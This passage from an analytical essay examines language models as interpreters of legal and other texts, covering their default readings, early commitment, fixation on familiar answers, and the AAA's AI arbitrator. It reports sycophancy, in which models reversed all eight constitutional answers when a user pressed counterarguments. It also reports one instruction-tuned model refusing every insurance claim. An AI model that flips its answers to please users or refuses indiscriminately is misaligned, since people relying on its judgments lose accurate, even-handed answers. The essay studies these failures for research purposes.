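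People in the original survey could say they couldn't decide, but the models had to choose. The researchers also picked mostly models with little training beyond the first stage, to test the argument that a huge quantity of text is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning. Newer systems seem less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was fairly robust to rewording but still tracked human judgments poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which reviews work from the same research group, reports that leading commercial models depend less on wording than small ones do but still sometimes give implausible answers.

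Greater steadiness makes it harder for a lawyer to get a different answer from a model by rephrasing the question, which answers one objection to using models. But it strengthens another objection, because a model that reads a clause oddly will now do so however anyone asks.

### Where the leaning comes from

Newsom thought that models might capture ordinary usage because their training text ranges from great novels to comment threads. Purushothama and colleagues tested several models before and after later training in following instructions, and found that this training noticeably changed the models' default readings, which suggests that those readings don't come only from the original text.

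| Model | Disputes judged "covered" before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 28 of 138 | 59 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 |
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 |
| OLMo 7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 |

In 84 disputes, a majority of people found coverage. Instruction training brought Llama 70B and Llama 3B closer to that number, although Llama 3B went from finding coverage too often to finding it too seldom. The same training made Llama 8B refuse every claim and Gemma 7B allow nearly all of them. Extreme answers like these aren't readings of the policies, though they would look like a strong default to someone who asked about only one dispute. They show that what a developer does after the first stage of training can matter more than the text the model learned from.

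Even the part that comes from text may not reflect how people use words. Purushothama and colleagues think a model asked about meaning probably imitates what people have written about language, such as dictionary entries and forum discussions. Earlier research found that another model, InstructGPT, overestimated how much people would agree about these insurance disputes. Judges and members of the public made the same mistake about each other. Showing InstructGPT a few examples reduced its error.

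Fuller's judge picks a label because it is familiar. The closest equivalent in a model would be defaulting to a reading because it was common in the training text. The answer about the toboggan fits this well, but none of these experiments varied how common a reading was, so the link between familiarity and a model's default reading remains an inference.

### Supreme Court cases without a method

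In the newest test, reported in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten current models to decide 110 US Supreme Court cases, given the facts and central legal question of each. Each case had one opinion for the Court and one dissent, which answered that question in opposite ways. When the prompt contained nothing about any judge's philosophy, the models sided with the Court 91 per cent of the time, ranging from 77 per cent for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

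The researchers then added a profile of a particular justice, without naming the justice to the models, and asked them to predict that justice's answer. A model had drawn up the profile from the justice's earlier opinions, placing the justice on 14 scales, such as whether law depends on morality or only on what lawmakers have enacted. The predictions were right 83 per cent of the time when the justice had written for the Court but only 41 per cent of the time when the justice had dissented. In the other 59 per cent of dissents, the models chose the Court's answer.

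This looks like a strong default that an explicit description of another philosophy only partly shifts, but there are less interesting explanations. The Court had decided all the cases by June 2025, so the models may have learned the outcomes in training. A model that recognised the facts could give the Court's answer without interpreting anything. Also, a justice's general philosophy doesn't settle every vote, so a model may be right to give the profile limited weight. Running the test on cases the Court hasn't yet decided would show how much of the 91 per cent comes from memory.

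Zheng and colleagues see strong potential in the results. The models were right 62 per cent of the time on average across both kinds of opinion, and the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right 71 per cent of the time. Every case has one answer on each side, so a model that ignored the profile would have scored 50 per cent. The profile helped, but most of the models still got dissenting views wrong more often than right.

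### One answer to a contested phrase

Most of these experiments required a yes or no answer, so they can't show whether the models would have mentioned another reading if they had been free to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue over the meaning. The phrase doesn't cover words that have only one sensible meaning in context. They don't think every such choice is harmful, since a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful.

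Their example from Iowa shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A state law prohibited school library books that depicted "sex acts". In 2023 one school district had ChatGPT screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible alludes to sex, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it depicts sex acts. If the answer is only a yes or a no, whoever reads the results can't tell that the book was a borderline case.

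Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish several kinds of possible harm. Some affect the process of interpretation: people stop deliberating, lose the skill of working through an unclear text, and shift the power to settle its meaning from publicly accountable officials to the companies that design models. Others affect the answer a person receives. She doesn't learn that there were alternatives, and she may mistake a value judgment for a neutral fact, as when an employer asks which candidate is most "qualified" and gets a name. Others build up over time. An early interpretation becomes harder to revise as other people reuse it, different models converge on the same readings, and people become less tolerant of uncertainty. A model can also break an agreement that depended on vague words by giving them a meaning that some of the parties never accepted.

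This argument about risks rests on examples and other people's research, and it does not measure how often models reduce a contested term to one meaning or how much harm follows. People also settle the meaning of contested words all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that a model differs because so many people can question it cheaply, because they tend to treat its polished reply as final, and because its interpretation, unlike a court's, has no named author and no right of appeal. A court that used a model and published its own reasons would still have those safeguards.

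Gur-Arieh and colleagues also object that He and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as a source of inconsistency that instructions or redrafting should reduce. They see it as a sign that reasonable people hold different moral views, and they would be more worried if all five models had agreed, because the agreement would hide the choice between those views. The principle seems right, but the 85 per cent figure for "humanity's benefit" illustrates it poorly if much of the disagreement was about whether a harmless reply has to mention humanity.

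### The case for relying on a default reading

Some judges think that legal words should have the meaning ordinary readers would give them. On that view, a language model's default reading would be useful evidence if it matched ordinary readers' understanding, and a judge's own sense of a word is not a strong alternative. Judges in the sandblasting survey thought that about 70 per cent of their colleagues agreed with them, regardless of whether most or hardly any actually did.

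Purushothama and colleagues discuss research in which Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputes that American courts had already decided. The model gave the same answer as most laypeople in 78 per cent of the disputes, and in 83 per cent of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. That objection would be decisive if the judge had a more accurate alternative, but if courts miss the public's understanding just as often, it applies equally to a judge working alone.

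Defining a match with ordinary meaning is harder. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites experiments by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia in which dictionaries, large collections of text and ordinary people's intuitions led to different meanings. A model's reading could therefore match a survey but not a dictionary, and a judge would still have to decide which one matters legally.

Predictability is a separate advantage, worth having even if the default reading were not the best one. Arbel and Hoffman argued that a cheap and predictable method would be a major advance for contracts, because the parties could find out in advance how a court would read their words. An assembly unsure whether a broadcast behind locked doors was "in public" could ask a model before it voted. A judge can also publish her question and the model's answer, as Newsom did, whereas judges rarely explain why they preferred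 one dictionary definition to another.

For this to work, everyone must know which model, version and prompt the court will use, and the model's answer must stay the same when the wording changes. Neither the small models in the insurance test nor the panel that judged Claude's rules came close to meeting these conditions. A current model might meet them if its developer doesn't replace it between the agreement and the lawsuit.

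### The same interpreter in every dispute

Suppose that one model interprets a founding charter whenever a dispute arises, and that a contested word in the charter comes up in 1,000 disputes. Among human judges, 70 per cent would read the word broadly and 30 per cent narrowly. The model always reads it broadly. Suppose also that the broad reading has a 70 per cent chance of being the better one.

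| | Wrong decisions if the broad reading is better | Wrong decisions if the narrow reading is better | Average, given the 70 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 300 | 700 | 420 |
| One model | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |

On these invented numbers, the model makes fewer mistakes on average and treats people in the same position alike. The distinctive problem is that if its reading is wrong, it is wrong for everybody, and there are no contrary decisions to reveal the mistake. With human judges, 300 people would get the less common answer, which would show the others that the word was open to argument. A higher court could then compare the two sets of reasons and choose between them.

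Corbo makes a similar argument about "algorithmic monoculture", the dependence of many institutions on the same system. He draws on Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that an algorithm can be more accurate than the alternatives for any one user and yet lower the overall quality of decisions when everyone adopts it. Corbo worries that in law, small errors would become precedents and unusual circumstances would go unnoticed. Nobody has measured these effects in courts.

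Human judges are not independent readers either, because they share training, follow precedent, and come from a narrow part of society. In the sandblasting dispute, most judges gave the same answer, while the public divided almost evenly. The difference between judges and a model is therefore one of degree, though even a small minority of judges can write a dissent.

Using several models would restore some variety, though perhaps not much. The five models that judged Claude's rules came from three families, yet all leaned Broad on average. All ten models in the Supreme Court test leaned towards the Court's answer, whatever the reason.

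The effect of a broad leaning on a founding text would depend on the clause. A broad reader gives an assembly more power if its charter lets it "regulate trade", but may restrict it more if the charter requires it to meet "in public". Over many disputes, such a reader would expand the powers in a text made up largely of grants of power and tighten the restrictions in one made up largely of limits. This is speculative, since He and colleagues tested rules for a chatbot's replies, not clauses that divide power between institutions.

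The choice between readings also needs a reason. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that judges should apply a rule where its meaning is plain, but have to choose between open alternatives in light of some social aim where it is truly unclear. A human judge can state that aim, and others can challenge it. A model's default reading comes from its training, and any reason the model gives for that reading may not be what produced it.

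Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a check proposed by Dave Wilner, a content-policy specialist. The model judges each case several times, using different paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who may need to clarify it. The check thus uses the model's sensitivity to wording to find unclear rules. It would work less well with a model that is less sensitive to wording, because that model could give the same one-sided reading under every paraphrase, and the case would not be referred for review.

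## Early commitment and opposing argument in language models

Fuller's judge goes wrong while hearing a case, but a model has a default reading before anyone describes the case to it. To find the judge's failure in a model, researchers have to show that the model commits to an answer partway through the material and discounts what follows.

### Answers that come too early

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A program playing the user revealed at most one piece per message, so a model might receive Jay's rate and his goal before the fact about melting. At that point three hours looks right, but the correct answer is five.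 The model could ask a question instead of answering.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when instructions arrived in pieces over several messages than when they arrived whole. Splitting the instructions lost little information, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95 per cent of their original performance. The models also had several chances to answer, since each conversation continued until the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

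In the coding and arithmetic tasks, models scored 31 out of 100 on average when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they gave it in the last fifth. All 15 models scored lower when they answered early. But Laban and Hayashi sorted the conversations by timing afterwards, so part of the gap may reflect which problems lead a model to answer early.

They also tried repeating the information. The table shows GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks.

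| How GPT-4o received the information | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One new piece per message | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One new piece per message, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the last message it received contained all the pieces than when it started with them. The only difference was the conversation in between, including the model's own earlier attempts. This resembles the strong imprint that Fuller described, but it isn't clear that familiarity caused it, because the experiment did not vary how common the models' early assumptions were.

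Anyone can give the complete record to a fresh copy of a model, whereas a court can't erase a judge's memory of the first week of a trial. In a dispute over a charter, the text and both sides' arguments can be ready before the model sees any of them. Early commitment should then be largely avoidable, though the model's default reading would remain.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from miscommunication between user and model about what the user wants, not from a lack of ability. They report a method that significantly reduces the loss in a range of models. This shows that the problem can be treated, but not that newer models no longer have it. The scores above come from models released by spring 2025.

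### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Familiarity plays a larger part in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which altered well-known mathematics problems and logic puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. One puzzle asks how many rabbits a breeding pair will produce, and the standard answer is the Fibonacci sequence, in which the numbers keep growing. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and still produced the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic game of moving discs between pegs, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

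Jang and colleagues wrote 164 such problems, 80 of them puzzles. They compared models that answer fairly directly with related models, or settings of the same model, that generate long reasoning first. To separate stubbornness from misreading, they counted only the attempts in which the early reasoning had registered the altered condition, as judged by another model. These are the shares of correct answers to the puzzles:

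| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 66% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% |

Reasoning for longer made some of these models much worse and left Gemini about the same. When a model went wrong, its reasoning tended to drift further towards the familiar solution as it went on. This is a reason to doubt that a model will catch its own hasty reading simply by thinking more.

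Suspecting a typing error is a way of explaining evidence away, as the German lawyers did when they decided that an inconvenient witness had been badly placed to hear. The suspicion can be reasonable, since people do mistype, and someone who sends a near-copy of a famous puzzle may well want the famous answer.

Telling the model to trust the question helped only somewhat. On altered problems from an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B answered 33 per cent correctly without a hint and between 38 and 45 per cent with one, depending on the hint. Cutting its reasoning short raised the figure to 54 per cent, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75 to 31 per cent, because it needed the same reasoning that had misled it on the altered ones. Jang and colleagues tested only mathematics and puzzles, and they leave open whether models behave this way in fields where correct reasoning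 looks different.

### Patients who almost have the usual disease

Medicine is one such field. Jonathan Kim and others found in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) that models put common patterns ahead of evidence about the individual patient. Chen, Zhu and colleagues followed with a much larger test on newer models in *MedEinst* (2026). They call the failure the Einstellung effect, a psychologists' term for sticking to a familiar approach when the problem needs a different one.

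The researchers built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In each pair, they changed the correct diagnosis by replacing the few details that distinguish two diseases. For example, one case might describe a patient whose racing heart and breathlessness fit a panic attack. The altered case would keep nearly all of this but add a swollen calf and a recent long flight, which point to a blood clot in the lung. Their main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the altered one.

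GPT-5 repeated its original diagnosis in 52 per cent of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43 per cent. GPT-5 switched to the correct new diagnosis in only 29 per cent and named some other disease in the remaining 19 per cent. The effect therefore persisted in the leading models of late 2025. More capable models were not clearly less prone to it, since GPT-5 and Gemini diagnosed the most original cases correctly but still had two of the higher rates of repetition. Models released since then may do better.

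Chen and colleagues also examined the reasoning behind the errors. In over 35 per cent of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive symptoms. Where it did mention them, it analysed them too little in 43 per cent of cases and rationalised the original diagnosis in 22 per cent. These three failures match the three possible meanings of Fuller's "diverted attention".

The results match Fuller's theory well, but not completely. Errors were common for diseases that resemble very common conditions such as flu and anxiety, which suggests that familiarity matters. But the researchers chose original cases in which the two competing diseases were almost equally probable, so the diagnosis a model kept was not always the more ordinary one. Models also received each case all at once, so although they discounted contrary details, the experiment can't show that they had settled on an answer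 before reaching those details.

Three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, helped check the altered cases, and the researchers kept a case only if at least two of the three agreed that it pointed to the new disease. Yet when the same models had to name a diagnosis themselves, each gave the old one in 46 to 61 per cent of the pairs whose original case it had solved. Perhaps a model can recognise the less familiar answer once somebody names it, as an advocate would, or perhaps it tends to agree with whatever answer it is asked to confirm.

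### Two constitutional questions

Language models' tendency to agree is the main difficulty in interpreting a small trial in Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025). They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) and Claude 3 Opus to write opinions as US Supreme Court justices. One question was whether the Constitution forbids every ban on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb. The other was whether the Court should overrule a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions. The models had to apply the law as it stood on June 1, 2022, before the Court changed it on both subjects.

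Coan and Surden held separate conversations with two language models. In some, they prescribed no method of interpretation. In others, they prescribed either a liberal approach, under which the Constitution's meaning develops over time, or originalism, which follows what the words meant to the public when they became law. They described originalism in two ways, and the longer description emphasised that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges may then rely on precedent and moral reasoning. Both models gave the same answers.

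| Method in the prompt | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule the 2003 decision? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal, developing meaning | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

(According to the accompanying discussion, the long description led both models to follow precedent on both questions, but this conflicts with the last "yes".) When no method was prescribed, the models followed existing precedent, much as the newer models in Zheng and colleagues' test sided with the Court.

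Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments to each answer. Against the abortion opinion, for example, they pointed out that the Constitution never mentions abortion, that state legislatures have more democratic legitimacy than judges, and that abortion was widely illegal when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment. The prompt included no defence of the original answer and ended with an instruction to "rewrite your decision" with a clear yes or no. Both models reversed all eight of their answers.

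These models gave up their first answer at once, the opposite of what Fuller feared. This doesn't contradict the rabbit puzzles or the medical cases, where the text contained a contrary detail that nobody pointed out, while here a user insisted on one. A model could well keep its first answer despite contrary facts in the text but drop it when a person objects. An advocate could then easily change the model's answer, but might change it for the worse.

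Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to agree with whoever is pressing it, whatever the merit of the argument. One reason to think so is that any first-year law student could have produced these arguments, so they had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, and a model that had already taken them into account had little reason to change its answer. Another is that the reversals went both ways. With no method prescribed, the models first protected abortion and then allowed bans, while under the short description of originalism they first allowed bans and then protected abortion.

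But the instruction to rewrite the decision may have sounded like a request for a different decision, and a model that complied would be following instructions rather than flattering anyone. Coan and Surden say the trial was "not a robust experiment" and suggest that a better one would give the models both parties' briefs and repeat each question hundreds or thousands of times.

They also doubt that a judge could solve the problem by limiting the counterarguments to those in the parties' briefs, a limit they call arbitrary. That seems too harsh, since each party has a reason to include its best arguments and courts already decide cases on the arguments the parties present. If the model's answer favors whichever brief comes last, the arbitrary part would be the order of the briefs.

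### Why a changed answer proves little

Suppose a model's first answer is right in a share *p* of disputes. After an opposing argument, it corrects a share *a* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *b* of its right ones. Its accuracy is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If a model starts out right 70 per cent of the time and reverses every answer, as Coan and Surden's models did, its accuracy drops to 30 per cent. If it instead corrects 60 per cent of its wrong answers and abandons 20 per cent of its right ones, its accuracy rises four points to 74 per cent, though it changes its answer in 32 per cent of disputes. Opposing argument improves this model only if the rate at which it corrects wrong answers is more than 7/3 of the rate at which it abandons right ones. A model that starts out more accurate needs a higher ratio, because it has more right answers to lose.

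Constitutional questions rarely have the kind of answer needed to measure *a* and *b*, but researchers can still test whether a model responds to the strength of an argument or only to whoever spoke last.

In the town example, the charter requires the assembly to meet "in public", but the assembly broadcast its meeting from behind locked doors. The phrase could require open doors, or a broadcast could be enough. Lawyers write a strong and a weak argument for each reading, all equally long and equally confident. The strong argument for open doors relies on the clause about removing people who disturb the meeting, and the weak one on a clause about the town seal. The strong argument for the broadcast relies on holding the assembly to account, and the weak one on how much the cameras cost. Other lawyers, who don't know which arguments are meant to be strong, rate them all. The model then receives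 one argument for each reading in each fresh conversation, and every pair appears in both orders.

The table shows what three imaginary models would decide. The third always keeps its default reading, which is that a broadcast is enough.

| Arguments, in the order the model hears them | Follows the stronger argument | Follows the last speaker | Keeps its default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for open doors, then weak for broadcast | Open doors | Broadcast | Broadcast |
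| Weak for broadcast, then strong for open doors | Open doors | Open doors | Broadcast |
| Weak for open doors, then strong for broadcast | Broadcast | Broadcast | Broadcast |
| Strong for broadcast, then weak for open doors | Broadcast | Open doors | Broadcast |

No single row is enough to tell all of these models apart. In the second row, for instance, a sycophantic model and a discerning one both choose open doors. A further check is to present two strong arguments, or two weak ones, and then swap their order, which should not change the decision.

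A real model would probably respond to both the strength of an argument and when it is presented. Suppose it chooses the "open doors" reading in 90 per cent of runs when a strong argument for that reading comes last and in 70 per cent when it comes first. With a weak argument, the figures are 50 and 30 per cent. Strength then changes the rate by 40 percentage points and order by 20. Advocates would help such a model somewhat, but a court using it should run each dispute in both orders and treat a changed answer as a sign that the model can't settle the matter.

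A model that favors the later argument isn't necessarily being sycophantic. Like the students in the 1972 experiment, it may give more weight to what comes last. Researchers could distinguish sycophancy from this order effect by labelling the arguments as two anonymous briefs in some trials and having the user endorse one of them in others. They should also include conversations in which the user asks the model to reconsider without offering an argument. If the model reverses its judgment as often in these conversations, the arguments probably aren't causing the reversals.

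### Copies of one model on both sides

So far the opposing arguments have come from people. It would be cheaper to have one copy of a model argue for the parent, another for the town, and a third decide.

A copy of the model can act as the parent's lawyer, but it has the same default reading as the other two copies. If it takes "in public" to mean that anyone can watch, it may argue that the town announced the broadcast too late or that the sound failed, and never mention open doors. The two copies acting as lawyers would disagree vigorously about the broadcast while sharing the crucial assumption about what "in public" means. The copy acting as judge would be unlikely to notice, because it would share that assumption too.

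Some invented numbers show why adding copies might not help. Suppose a model finds the unfamiliar reading in 20 per cent of attempts. If attempts succeed or fail independently, five of them will find it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

But if the model always finds it in one dispute out of five and never in the other four, the probability stays at 20 per cent however many copies take part. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, because there is randomness in how a model picks words.

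In their medical test, Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B on its own, a system they had designed, and two arrangements in which several copies of Qwen3-32B work on a diagnosis together. One arrangement, MDAgent, has the copies debate in different roles. The other, DyLAN, selects the copies that seem to contribute most.

| Arrangement | Original cases diagnosed correctly | Repeated the old diagnosis after solving the original | Both cases in a pair correct |
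|---|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 40% | 43% | 12% |
| MDAgent | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| DyLAN | 32% | 42% | 8% |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 69% | 34% | 24% |

The groups of copies hardly reduced the tendency to repeat the old diagnosis, and they got fewer cases right overall. Chen and colleagues think discussion reinforced the most common answer. Both arrangements are meant to produce a joint diagnosis, so they resemble a committee more than two opposing advocates. A copy told to defend the rival disease might have done better.

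Their own system works more like considering the opposite, with no advocate taking part. For each candidate disease, it looks for evidence that would distinguish it from the others, identifies what else should be present if the patient had that disease, and counts missing evidence against it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the system also searches medical literature and draws on thousands of practice cases that GPT-5 had helped to correct. Without the practice cases, the system repeated the old diagnosis 38 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the debating copies, though it diagnosed far more of the original cases correctly.

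Something similar may work for legal texts. Coan and Surden asked two models whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission under the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. The models reached opposite conclusions, depending on whether they took "soldier" literally. When asked for various perspectives instead, both models gave several, and ChatGPT's included textualist, originalist and privacy-based readings. The models could produce rival readings but didn't when the question called for a single answer.

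Coan and Surden therefore advise judges to ask for competing perspectives and to phrase each question in several ways. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) go further in *Generative Misinterpretation*, arguing that language models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers at all. Asking for perspectives takes little effort, and it would probably have brought up the open-doors reading of the charter. But a list of readings gives each one a sentence or two, whereas an advocate searches for the clause and the facts that make her reading persuasive. The list may be incomplete too, because the same model that overlooked a reading writes the list.

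Advocates from different developers might overlook different things, though He and colleagues found that models from different families can share a leaning. Human lawyers have a further advantage because their clients can tell them facts that no model could learn from the charter, such as that forty parents were standing outside in the rain.

To test how much this matters, researchers could keep one model as the judge and vary only the advocates: two copies of that model, two models from different developers, or two human lawyers. Using disputes in which experts had already identified an unfamiliar but serious reading, they would count how often each pair of advocates raised it and, separately, how often the judge adopted it when it was right. Better advocates would be the remedy if copies rarely raised the reading but the judge responded well when they did, but would not help if the judge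 ignored the reading no matter who raised it.

### The AI arbitrator

One system already gives human parties a role before a model drafts a decision. The American Arbitration Association runs arbitrations, in which people agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. On November 3, 2025, it announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it.

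The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how the system handles a case. The parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarises them, and each party checks the summary for accuracy. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains the parties' check of the summary by noting that people often feel a judge or arbitrator did not understand their evidence or arguments. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page also lists a second check, in which the parties review the system's analysis of the case, including the issues it has identified as important.

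In this design, the model receives both sides' written cases before it forms a view, as a German civil judge does. Checking the summaries helps catch facts the model has missed, which accounted for over a third of GPT-5's errors in the medical test. A contractor who sees that the summary leaves out a delay notice has good reason to object. The check does less to correct how much weight the model gives a fact, because the model can summarize the notice accurately and still treat it as unimportant when it drafts the award. Reviewing the list of issues could help more. If the dispute depends on what "completion" means and the system has treated the meaning as obvious, the party who needs the other meaning can object before the model drafts the award.

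Sycophancy could also bias the model at the same point. If one party sends ten forceful corrections and the other sends none, a compliant model may favour the party that complained. The Association could check for this by rerunning the case with the corrections reordered, or reworded in a neutral tone.

The human arbitrator comes last and starts from the model's draft, which gives her a tentative theory of the case with supporting citations. This puts her in much the same position as a judge who reads the prosecution's file before the hearing. She should probably read the parties' own submissions before the draft if reading order affects her as it affected the medical students.
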